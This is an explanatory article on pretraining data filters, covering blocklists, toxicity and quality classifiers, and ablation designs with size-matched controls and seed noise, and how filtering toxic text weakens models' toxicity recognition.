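# Training models on filtered-out data to reveal what capabilities a filter removes

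## What data filters remove before training

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Before pretraining, developers run the text they collect through data filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove some documents and sometimes single tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers design most filters to remove unwanted text, such as navigation menus, spam, pornography and abuse, and some newer ones to remove knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

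A filter can also remove abilities that nobody meant to lose. It judges documents by features it can measure, and text with the unwanted features may also teach the model something useful. For instance, a model that has seen little abuse tends to be worse at recognising it. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether they saw the text the filter removed, then compare their abilities. Developers seldom publish such a test. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) looked at 17 well-known models and found that even developers who described their filters rarely explained why they chose them or what effect they had.

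### From web pages to a corpus

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Its October 2026 archive alone contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The pages cover nearly every subject, and developers have to strip out the HTML and decide which of the remaining text to keep. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) surveyed published practice in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* and found that developers usually filter for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter for toxicity.

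Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by applying simple rules to the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The rules drop any line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark. They also drop any document that has fewer than five sentences, that contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English. Finally, they drop any document that contains a word on a blocklist.

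Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 in three versions so that others could see what the filtering rules removed. The English pages in the snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens. Applying every rule except the blocklist left 198 billion, and the blocklist cut that to 156 billion, about 11% of the starting text. The blocklist removed fewer than 8% of the documents that reached it but 21% of the tokens, so the documents it removed were on average about three times as long as those it kept. This is as expected, since a single listed word anywhere in a document triggers the rule and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

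The blocklist's makers wrote it to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false alarm does little harm there, but in a training corpus it removes a whole document. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the blocked documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. They judged only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, to be largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web corpora altogether.

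Rules that look harmless can also remove too much text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports tests of C4's rules, one at a time, for FineWeb, a later web corpus. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The FineWeb team still dropped the rule because of how much text it removed, and wrote milder rules that did better and removed less.

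Some filters use only a page's web address, not its text. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) first checks each address against a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and scores it for suspicious words. Later steps discard about half of the documents for not being English, 24% of the remainder for poor quality and 12% as duplicates. Filters sometimes also remove text that is considered good. The same pipeline excludes Wikipedia and other well-known good sources because the developers planned to combine the corpus with curated collections that already contained them.

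EleutherAI, an open research group, filtered the Pile mainly by choosing its sources, and left out some candidates as too toxic or explicit (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). The dataset combines 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of mostly English text. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up 18%, biomedical papers 14% and one large collection of books 12%. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt company Enron. Because each part is labeled, an experimenter can remove one and leave the others alone, which is harder with a general web scrape.

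Filtering has since become much stricter. DCLM, a research project on choosing training data, collected 240 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl before 2023. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) report in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the project's filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. To see which parts of the DCLM pipeline remove the text, they applied some of them separately to a random sample of 670 million tokens.

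| Filter | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a language classifier scores too low for English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Everything above, and the catch of several similar rules | 13% |
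| DCLM-Baseline | Everything above, then duplicates and text that a quality classifier scores too low | 2.1% |

The top three filters overlap heavily. If they worked independently they would leave about 6% of the tokens between them, yet together with several more rules they leave 13%, so many documents must fail more than one test. Those are probably the documents whose loss costs least. The bottom row is more delicate. Removing duplicates and applying the quality classifier takes out about five sixths of the text that had already passed every rule, and at that stage much depends on what the classifier counts as quality. (The 2.1% is higher than the figure for the full corpus perhaps because a small random sample contains fewer copies of its own pages.)

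### Classifiers and their thresholds

A classifier is a small model that scores each document. The developer picks a threshold, the score at which the filter removes a document. Much of the evidence on the drawbacks of filtering comes from experiments with two such classifiers, one for toxicity and one for quality.

Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely to be toxic). Jigsaw trained it on forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found 29 that used it to filter training data.

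One review gives several reasons to be careful with toxicity scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw publicly defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people ...", but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either half of that definition. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a test set that was half toxic and half not, which no real corpus resembles. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, or that the text is 70% as bad as it could be. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so if a pipeline submits a long document whole, the score reflects only its opening paragraph.

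Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers, so its scores changed over time. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. The same threshold can therefore filter out different text depending on when it was applied. Soon nobody will be able to check which version a filter used, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

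Unlike a toxicity filter, which is trained to recognize text to remove, a quality classifier is trained to recognize text to keep. Developers choose a reference collection they trust and train the classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a set of web pages called WebText. For GLaM and PaLM, Google used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and for LLaMA, Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites. A good score means that a document resembles the reference collection, so accurate, useful and rare text can still score badly if it reads like none of those sources. Longpre and colleagues found this in the Pile, where biomedical papers, academic papers and code all scored low on predicted quality.

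Google's quality classifier scores text from 0 for high quality to 1 for low, and Perspective API scores toxicity. When both were applied to a version of C4 without the word blocklist, they removed very different amounts of text at the same threshold. At 0.9, the toxicity filter removed 5% of the corpus and the quality filter removed 27%. At 0.7, they removed 14% and 54%.

Toxicity and quality filters tend to remove different text. Documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than documents with low ones, and they were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. This is partly because books contain well-edited sentences along with strong language and erotic scenes. A toxicity filter can therefore remove text from books that a quality filter would have kept.

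### Filters from elsewhere

Few teams build all of their filtering tools themselves. C4's makers took their word list from outside, and Longpre and colleagues took their quality classifier from Google's earlier models. Perspective API's users could not inspect it. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or which texts they saw, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure the service's biases but cannot trace their causes. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, it marks profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It is therefore quite possible that nobody on a team knows which kinds of harmless text its filter scores badly.

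Projects now also reuse whole corpora that other organisations have already filtered. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data pipeline of Marin, an open project for training language models. Marin starts from 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which come from four organisations. A quality scorer places each document in one of five bands, and another model assigns it one of 40 topics. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how often to draw from each of the 200 combinations. Marin applies its quality scorer less strictly than earlier projects did, since low-scoring text can stay in at a lower rate. But the experiments can't measure the value of text that an upstream organisation had already discarded, because that text is in none of the 200 combinations.

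### Measuring what is missing

Researchers need some way to say how well a model predicts a text, and the basic measure is loss. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all *N* positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, the best model trained on the unfiltered sample reached a loss of 3.37. Its perplexity was therefore about 29, as if it were choosing each time among 29 equally likely tokens. Guessing uniformly at random from their vocabulary gives a loss of about 10.8 and a perplexity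 of about 49,000.

Perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer, so Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into bits per byte of text. This problem doesn't arise when an experimenter trains all the models with the same recipe.

A data ablation is an experiment that trains a model without one body of text to measure what changes. When Longpre and colleagues left Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, out of the Pile, their model's score on questions from Wikipedia fell by 1.3%.

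Most developers use an easier test of a filter, its effect on an average over many benchmarks, but that average can rise while one ability falls. A light quality filter that removed 9% of C4 raised the average score on question answering by 2.5%, while the score on questions about books fell by 2.2%. A developer who saw only the average would keep the filter and have no reason to look further. Hartmann and colleagues describe another problem with toxicity filters. If the same service filters the corpus and later grades the model, it makes the same kinds of mistakes both times, and the grade looks fine despite them.

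The other easy check is to read the discarded text. This can reveal that a filter meant for pornography also removed medical pages, but not what the model can no longer do, because the remaining text may teach the same things or the discarded text may have taught something no reader would guess. Dodge and colleagues predicted from their reading that models would do badly on text from and about minorities, but they trained no models to test this. Longpre and colleagues did train models, and the results were hard to predict from the text. Academic and biomedical writing had some of the worst quality scores, yet models improved most on questions about those subjects when the low-scoring text was removed.

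## How the comparison models are trained

The discarded text is a poor guide to what a model will lose, so researchers train models on different corpora and compare them. They keep the architecture, tokenizer and training settings fixed and vary only the text. They change the text in five main ways, each to answer a different question.

### Five designs

The simplest design compares a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the unfiltered corpus. This shows what a particular filter, at a particular threshold, does to the finished model, which is what a developer is most likely to want to know. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and further copies on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. The "unfiltered" corpus in such work may already have been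 filtered in other ways. C4's blocklist, for example, had removed many documents, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding a toxicity filter to a blocklist. A filtered corpus also usually still contains some of the unwanted text. According to *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, 15% of medical documents would stay in its corpus at the threshold that best balances missed documents against false alarms.

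In a threshold sweep, researchers train several models, using the same filter at a different strictness for each. Comparing the models shows how fast an ability declines as the filter tightens, and whether a mild setting gives most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Welbl and colleagues used toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, all stricter than the 0.95 to 0.3 that Longpre and colleagues tried.

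Sweeps are also the fair way to compare two filters, because a difference at a single threshold might only mean that one filter was stricter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing medical knowledge by dropping whole documents with doing so by dropping single tokens. They set the thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. The resulting curves let them compare the filters at points where the damage to medicine was equal, and token filtering did less damage to biology.

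The inverse filter removes the text that the normal filter rates best. It helps show whether an effect depends on which end of the classifier's scale is removed, or whether removing any text would have had much the same effect. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the normal quality filter at 0.9 and the inverse quality filter at 0.5 happened to leave the same share of C4, 73%. The model's average question-answering score rose by 1.2% with the normal filter and fell by 3.1% with the inverse one. Since the two corpora were the same size, the gap must come from their content or from noise, which is discussed below.

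Training a model only on the discarded text shows what a model could have learned from that text. If such a model did well on medical questions, the filter must have discarded medical knowledge. But the filtered model might have learned the same things from the retained text, which may be why this design is rare.

A substitute that requires no new training is to run existing models over the discarded text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) did this for a corpus of European Portuguese. For each filter, the researchers measured how well four existing models predicted 10,000 removed documents and 10,000 surviving ones. Text that the two quality filters removed was harder to predict than the surviving text, which the researchers took as confirmation that it was poor. But text that the repetition filter removed was the easiest of all to predict, because a model can predict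 repeated text by continuing the pattern. Predictability is therefore a weak guide to what a model can learn from a text. The researchers also chose the removed documents that scored worst on each filter's own measure, so the results give little information about borderline documents, where one would expect most of the mistakes.

Add-back training trains the filtered model further on the discarded text, or on other text about the same subject, to measure how much training it takes to recover the lost ability. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and measured how much training this took. For each model they used the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that reached this level in the fewest steps. A badly tuned learning rate would make an ability look more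 thoroughly removed than it is. *DETER* also measures the training needed, counting it in tokens and dividing by the number that an ordinary filtered model needs.

### Less text or different text

Suppose an experimenter has tested the filtered and unfiltered models on some ability *c*, and a higher score is better. The measured loss for that ability is

measured loss(*c*) = score(unfiltered) − score(filtered)

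This is a drop in a test score, which is not the same thing as the prediction loss that training minimizes. (If the test is itself a perplexity, the subtraction runs the other way.)

The difficulty is that a filter does two things at once. It changes the mix of text, and it leaves less of it. A model trained on less text is usually somewhat worse whatever the missing text was, so part of the measured loss may have nothing to do with the filter's choices. The remedy is a third model, the size-matched control, trained on a corpus that the experimenter has cut at random to the size of the filtered one. The measured loss then splits into two parts:

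measured loss(*c*) = [score(unfiltered) − score(random cut)] + [score(random cut) − score(filtered)]

The difference in score between the unfiltered and random-cut models is the loss due to having less text, and the difference between the random-cut and filtered models is the loss due to which text was removed. For example, if the unfiltered model scores 62, the random-cut model 60 and the filtered model 55, the total loss is 7 points, of which 2 come from size and 5 from content.

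Adding almost any kind of text should recover the 2 points lost to the smaller corpus, but recovering the 5 points lost to the change in content requires the particular text that the filter removed, or a substitute for it. The change in content can also raise the score. If the filtered model had scored 63, a plain comparison with the unfiltered model would show a gain of 1 point, but the filter would have gained 3 points by improving the mix and lost 2 by shrinking the corpus. For this reason, published results may well understate the gains from quality filters.

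The randomly cut corpus has to contain as many tokens as the filtered one. The documents that C4's blocklist removed were unusually long, so a control that dropped the same number of documents at random would keep far too much text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) avoids this by keeping a fixed percentage of tokens, by default the top 10%, for every scoring method it tests. A token filter needs a token-level control. Rathi and Radford's mildest filter leaves medical tokens in the text but stops the model from learning to predict them, so the matching control would do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

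Neither of the two large ablations of toxicity filters has a control model trained on a random cut of the same size. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects, and they concede that this "may be due to the overall decrease in training data". Their other results suggest that size isn't the only cause. Three of their filtered versions of C4 kept between 73% and 76% of the text, but their effects differed. Compared with the full corpus, average question-answering performance fell by 2.0% with the toxicity filter and by 3.1% with the inverse quality filter, and it rose by 1.2% with the normal quality filter. Without a random cut for comparison, nobody can say how much of the 2.0% drop is due to removing toxic text in particular.

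Li, Chen and colleagues' *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) has the opposite problem. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the corpus, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of it cannot explain any harm they found. But the models with more 4chan text also had more text overall. A moderate amount of 4chan text raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and some of that rise might be due to the extra tokens alone. Adding the same number of C4 tokens instead would have shown whether it was.

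### Experiments with a size-matched control

A study of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, provides some of the clearest evidence that the control matters. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that models acquire this ability from passages in which two phrases follow the same template, such as two sentences that each give a death rate for a year. To find such pairs, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the later one better. They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token and trained on the altered text, which reduced in-context learning accuracy by 51%. Replacing the same number of tokens chosen at random reduced it by only 2%, so almost all of the effect came from which tokens they replaced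 rather than how many.

Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train models from scratch, so they continued training existing GPT-2 models, which had already learned the ability. Their result therefore shows how well training on the altered text made the models unlearn that ability. A model that had never seen the pairs might have learned the same ability another way.

Pretraining from scratch with a random baseline is common in work on filters meant to improve models. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports Gemma 3 models of several sizes trained on 172 billion tokens, chosen either by the filter or uniformly at random from the same three web datasets. Models trained on the filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) likewise compares its filter with documents drawn at random from the same pool, under the same training settings. In both cases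 the researchers wanted to know which tokens to choose for a training set of fixed size, so a random sample was the natural baseline. Work on removing toxic text doesn't start from a fixed number of tokens, which may be why it lacks this control.

Deleting examples at random can also work better than using a filter. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a filter that removes examples likely to teach unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The filter deleted 244 of 1,000 examples. The first random control deleted about twice as many, so it could not separate the effect of which examples were deleted from the effect of how many. The researchers therefore ran another control that deleted exactly 244. The filter did better than this control on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but on GPT-4.1 random deletion left less unwanted behaviour. A second,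 independent selection gave the same ranking. Without the matched control, any improvement on GPT-4.1 would have seemed to come from the filter's choice of examples.

Matching dataset sizes also matters when experimenters rewrite text instead of removing it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) compares models trained on original and paraphrased questions, and caps both sets at the same size in each subject. Otherwise, according to the paper, it is easy to mistake an effect of the amount of data for an effect of its content.

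### Equal steps or equal passes

When one corpus is smaller than another, the experimenter has to decide how long to train on it. If both models make the same number of full passes through their corpora, the one with the smaller corpus gets fewer training steps, which are parameter updates made after each batch of text, and may end up undertrained. Giving both models the same number of steps equalizes the amount of training, but the model with the smaller corpus then repeats its text more often. A model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text and can memorize it.

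Welbl and colleagues trained all of their models for 300,000 steps, although their three toxicity thresholds cut C4 to 85%, 57% and 22% of its documents. Under the strictest filter, each remaining document appeared in training about 4.5 times as often as it would have with the full corpus. They saw no sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had not begun to do well on its training text at the expense of new text. This eases the concern about memorization, but it doesn't show that a repeated document is as useful for training as a new one.

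Longpre and colleagues also trained every model for the same number of steps. Each run had 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences, at 512 tokens per sequence. This is about 185 billion tokens, or roughly one pass over their version of C4. The strictest quality filter left 46% of the corpus, so the model trained on it must have made about two passes over its data. It still beat the unfiltered model on average, so the filter's benefit outweighed any harm from the repetition.

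In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested whether a model's grasp of a fact depends on the documents that mention it. They used software to tag the people, places and things named in every C4 document. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, they counted a document as relevant if it named both Dante and Florence. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, from a handful to many thousands, and sampled 100 from each group. Then they deleted every document relevant to any sampled question, about 30% of C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remainder, using the same number of passes over the data as for the model trained on all of C4.

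The retrained model did much worse than an identical model trained on all of C4 on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had few. This is good evidence that deleting the documents that mention a fact can keep a model from learning it. But Kandpal and colleagues trained both models for a single pass, so the retrained one got 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse at everything. They therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. This only partly solves the problem, because a weaker model is likely to do worse on those questions too. Their deletions were also imprecise. When they read 300 of the documents marked as relevant, 33% held enough to answer the question, another 27% held something useful, and the rest held nothing useful. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have shown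 how much of the drop came from the smaller dataset alone.

Differences in corpus size also complicate comparisons between kinds of text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trains models for the same number of steps on each of ten real corpora, some much smaller than others. The smaller corpora are repeated more often, so differences between kinds of text are mixed up with differences in repetition. The paper therefore treats only comparisons between equally large corpora, and those on an artificial source, as free of this problem.

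The choice between equal steps and equal passes matters much less with a size-matched control. The filtered corpus and the random cut are the same size, so equal steps also means equal passes for them, and the comparison that gives the content part of the loss is fair either way. The choice affects only the size part of the loss. With equal steps, this part is the effect of rereading the same text, and with equal passes it also includes the effect of a shorter training run.

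When a developer has more text than computing power, the difference in size between the filtered and unfiltered corpora can stop affecting the comparison. Even a corpus as strictly filtered as DCLM-Baseline is large enough to train a model on one trillion tokens without repeating any text. An unfiltered model trained on the same number of tokens would see what amounts to a random sample of a larger pool. Corpus size matters again once the training run is longer than the filtered corpus. Mohri and colleagues varied model size and the number of training steps, and the loss curves for their filtered and unfiltered corpora crossed, so which corpus looks better can depend on when training stops.

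### Noise between runs

Two models trained on the same text with the same recipe get different scores, because training involves random choices such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

In the invented example above, suppose the experimenter trains three models with different seeds on each corpus, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two group averages is then √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8. The content part, 5 points, is about six times the standard error and is surely real. The size part, 2 points, is about 2.4 times the standard error, but with so few runs its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points either way and just includes zero. The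 two parts also aren't independent, because the random-cut score enters both with opposite signs. If the three control runs scored high by chance, the size part would shrink and the content part would grow by the same amount.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, which requires a lot of compute. Each of Welbl and colleagues' models took about five days on 128 of Google's TPU cores, so training on three corpora with three seeds each would have taken about 45 days on the same hardware. Li and colleagues' runs took at most 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, which let them train with two seeds for each mixture. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each and list "Single Shot Experiments" among their limitations.

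Their appendix still gives a rough idea of the noise. It reports results for the toxicity filters and the quality filters separately, and each set has its own line for the unfiltered C4 model, so the two lines should match. The scores below are for recognising abusive text, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Test | Unfiltered C4, beside the toxicity filters | Unfiltered C4, beside the quality filters | Difference |
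|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 93.1 | +1.9 |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 91.0 | −0.1 |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 87.4 | −1.6 |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | −0.7 |
| Average | 88.9 | 88.8 | −0.1 |

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have pretrained the unfiltered model twice, or pretrained it once and repeated the fine-tuning that each of these tests requires. The second explanation fits slightly better, because the model's scores for writing toxic text, which involve no fine-tuning, are closer to each other (84.6 and 84.1 on toxic prompts, and 41.8 both times on harmless ones). If the researchers did pretrain only once, the table understates the noise, because a second pretraining run would add more.

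On Social Bias Frames, the two baselines differ by 1.9 points, about as much as the filters changed the score. The toxicity filters lowered it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The inverse toxicity filter raised it by 2.0 points over the baseline printed beside it, but by only 0.1 over the other baseline. This test alone therefore doesn't support any conclusion.

The average over the four tests is less affected, because the discrepancies happen to cancel. If the two columns are independent draws, the four differences imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for a single score, close to the 1 point in the invented example. By that standard, the strictest toxicity filter, which lowered the average by 5.2%, had a real effect, while the 0.7% drop from the mildest could easily be noise. The average also fell a little further at each of the five settings as the threshold went from 0.95 to 0.3. If the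 filter had no effect, there would be a 1 in 120 chance of five scores falling in that order.

Experimenters can also reduce the noise by pairing runs. In an extreme case, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) tried to measure the effect of a single 194-token passage on a model. The researchers put the passage into one batch at step 200 of 9,536 and paired each run with another that had the same seed but not the passage, so nearly everything else was equal. They used eight seeds for each kind of passage. Even so, the effect faded during training, and the result depended heavily on when they measured it. Pairing helps less in a filter ablation, because removing a large share of the documents changes almost every batch, and the paired runs soon have little in common besides their starting values.

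Results could vary with which documents the random cut keeps, but this seems to matter little. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers drew five separate samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web corpora and trained a 400-million-parameter model on each sample. Models trained on samples of the same corpus differed little in accuracy. One random cut is therefore probably enough, and the money is better spent on training with more seeds.

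Which training stage the experimenter repeats also matters. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and repeated that training with three seeds. Such repeats capture the noise in the last stage of training but not in pretraining, the stage that used the filtered data. A longer test doesn't capture pretraining noise either, since extra questions only make the score of one particular model more precise.

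## What toxicity filters do to toxicity recognition

Developers remove toxic text from a corpus so that the model writes less abuse. This does reduce toxic writing, but it also tends to weaken toxicity recognition, the ability to tell that a text is abusive or hateful. That matters for a forum that uses a model to moderate posts, though it may matter less to a company that runs a chatbot and cares mostly about what the model writes. Some researchers also think that a model has to recognise abuse to avoid writing it, in which case the filter partly defeats its purpose.

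### Recognition and writing in the same models

In 2023 Longpre and colleagues measured both abilities in their 1.5-billion-parameter models. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on labelled examples from three datasets and then scored it on new ones. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies, Toxigen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, and DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote in successive rounds to fool a classifier. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one.

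The researchers tested writing without fine-tuning the models. Each model continued a set of sentence openings 25 times each, and the researchers counted the openings that led to at least one continuation with a Perspective API score of 0.5 or more. They did this separately for toxic openings, harmless openings, and openings that mention a gender, race or religion. The table shows the results for C4. The last two columns average the relative changes across the tests of each ability.

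| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Recognition | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
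| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4's word blocklist | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Inverse filter, 0.06 | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |

As the filter threshold tightened, toxic writing fell steadily, while recognition of toxicity fell slowly until the threshold reached 0.5 and then sharply. The model trained with the strictest filter still produced something toxic for 55% of the toxic openings, compared with 84.6% for the unfiltered model. Perspective API both filtered the corpus and graded the output, so the true reduction in toxic writing may be smaller.

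The last two columns understate how much the strictest filter hurt recognition. A recognition score of 50 means the model is guessing, so a 5.2% drop is larger than it sounds. The average score fell from 88.9 to 84.3, which means the share of pairs the model ordered wrongly rose from 11.1% to 15.7%. The filter roughly halved toxic writing but increased recognition errors by about 40%.

The loss also varied greatly by benchmark. At 0.3, the score on round 4 of DynaHate fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Toxigen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A developer who tested the filtered model on Toxigen alone would conclude that the filter had done almost no harm. A plausible reason is that Toxigen's hostility is mostly implicit. Such text often passes a toxicity filter, so the filtered model was still trained on plenty of it.

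The two DynaHate scores come from the same fine-tuned model, so one unlucky run could have lowered both. But they fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points, far more than the noise estimated earlier, so the sudden drop is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

Filtering the Pile had a similar but smaller effect. A threshold of 0.3 kept 60.1% of the text, almost the same share as in C4, but recognition fell by only 2.7% and toxic writing by 31.1%. The model trained on the filtered Pile still gave toxic continuations for 78.5% of the toxic openings, so more toxic text had probably survived the filter than in C4. Documents in the Pile are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and Perspective API scores only the start of a long input, which may explain part of the difference.

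C4's blocklist did worse than the classifier. It kept about as much text as the classifier did at the 0.5 threshold and reduced toxicity recognition by the same 1.8%, but it reduced toxic writing by 25.6%, compared with the classifier's 35.0%. On the Pile, the two performed about equally, but the blocklist discarded 29% of the text and the classifier 19%.

The inverse filter, which removed documents with toxicity scores below 0.06, gave the best recognition of any toxicity filter on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to anyone who wants a model for toxic domains. The average gain is 1.2 points, roughly twice its standard error if the noise estimate is right, so it is less certain than the loss at 0.3. The filter also made the model produce more toxic text, especially after harmless openings. The share of harmless openings that drew a toxic continuation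 rose from 41.8% to 49.6%, while the share for toxic openings rose by only about 3 points.

### The loss on unrelated questions

Filtering out toxic text at a threshold of 0.3 lowered question-answering performance on unrelated subjects by 2.7% on average. Performance fell by 4.4% on questions based on web pages and 3.8% on those based on Wikipedia, but by only 0.3% on academic questions. The inverse filter raised average performance by 1.7%, even though it also left less text to train on.

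Longpre and colleagues did not use a size-matched control, but a much smaller experiment did. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained very small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the models' social bias substantially and harmed general performance slightly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. In that setting, general performance fell because the corpus was smaller, while bias fell because of which sentences were removed. The result may not carry over to a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, because losing text is most likely to harm small models trained on little of it.

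### Evidence from inside the model

Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss in 2021 with a different method. Without changing the model, they trained a small classifier on its representations, the internal numbers it computes from a text. If the classifier can separate toxic from harmless text, the model must already encode the difference. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of all toxic texts that it flags, and equals 1 when the classifier makes no errors. The score was 0.78 for the model trained on all of C4 and 0.73 for the model trained on C4 filtered at their strictest threshold, 0.05.

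They called the drop modest, and it is a single measurement. But the result does not depend on fine-tuning the language model, so it suggests that the pretrained model itself lacked the ability. They also warned that the drop could weaken self-debiasing, a technique in which a model uses its own judgement of toxicity to steer its writing.

The filtered models' prediction losses show more clearly how specific the damage was. On the least toxic documents in C4, the mildest filter (threshold 0.2) raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.33. On the most toxic documents, the same filter raised it from 2.62 to 3.16, and the strictest filter raised it to 3.52, which is an increase in perplexity from about 14 to about 34. An unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters had a loss of 2.91 on these toxic documents, lower than any filtered model's. A general shortage of training text would have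 raised the loss on both kinds of document, so most of the increase on toxic text must be due to the content that the filter removed.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

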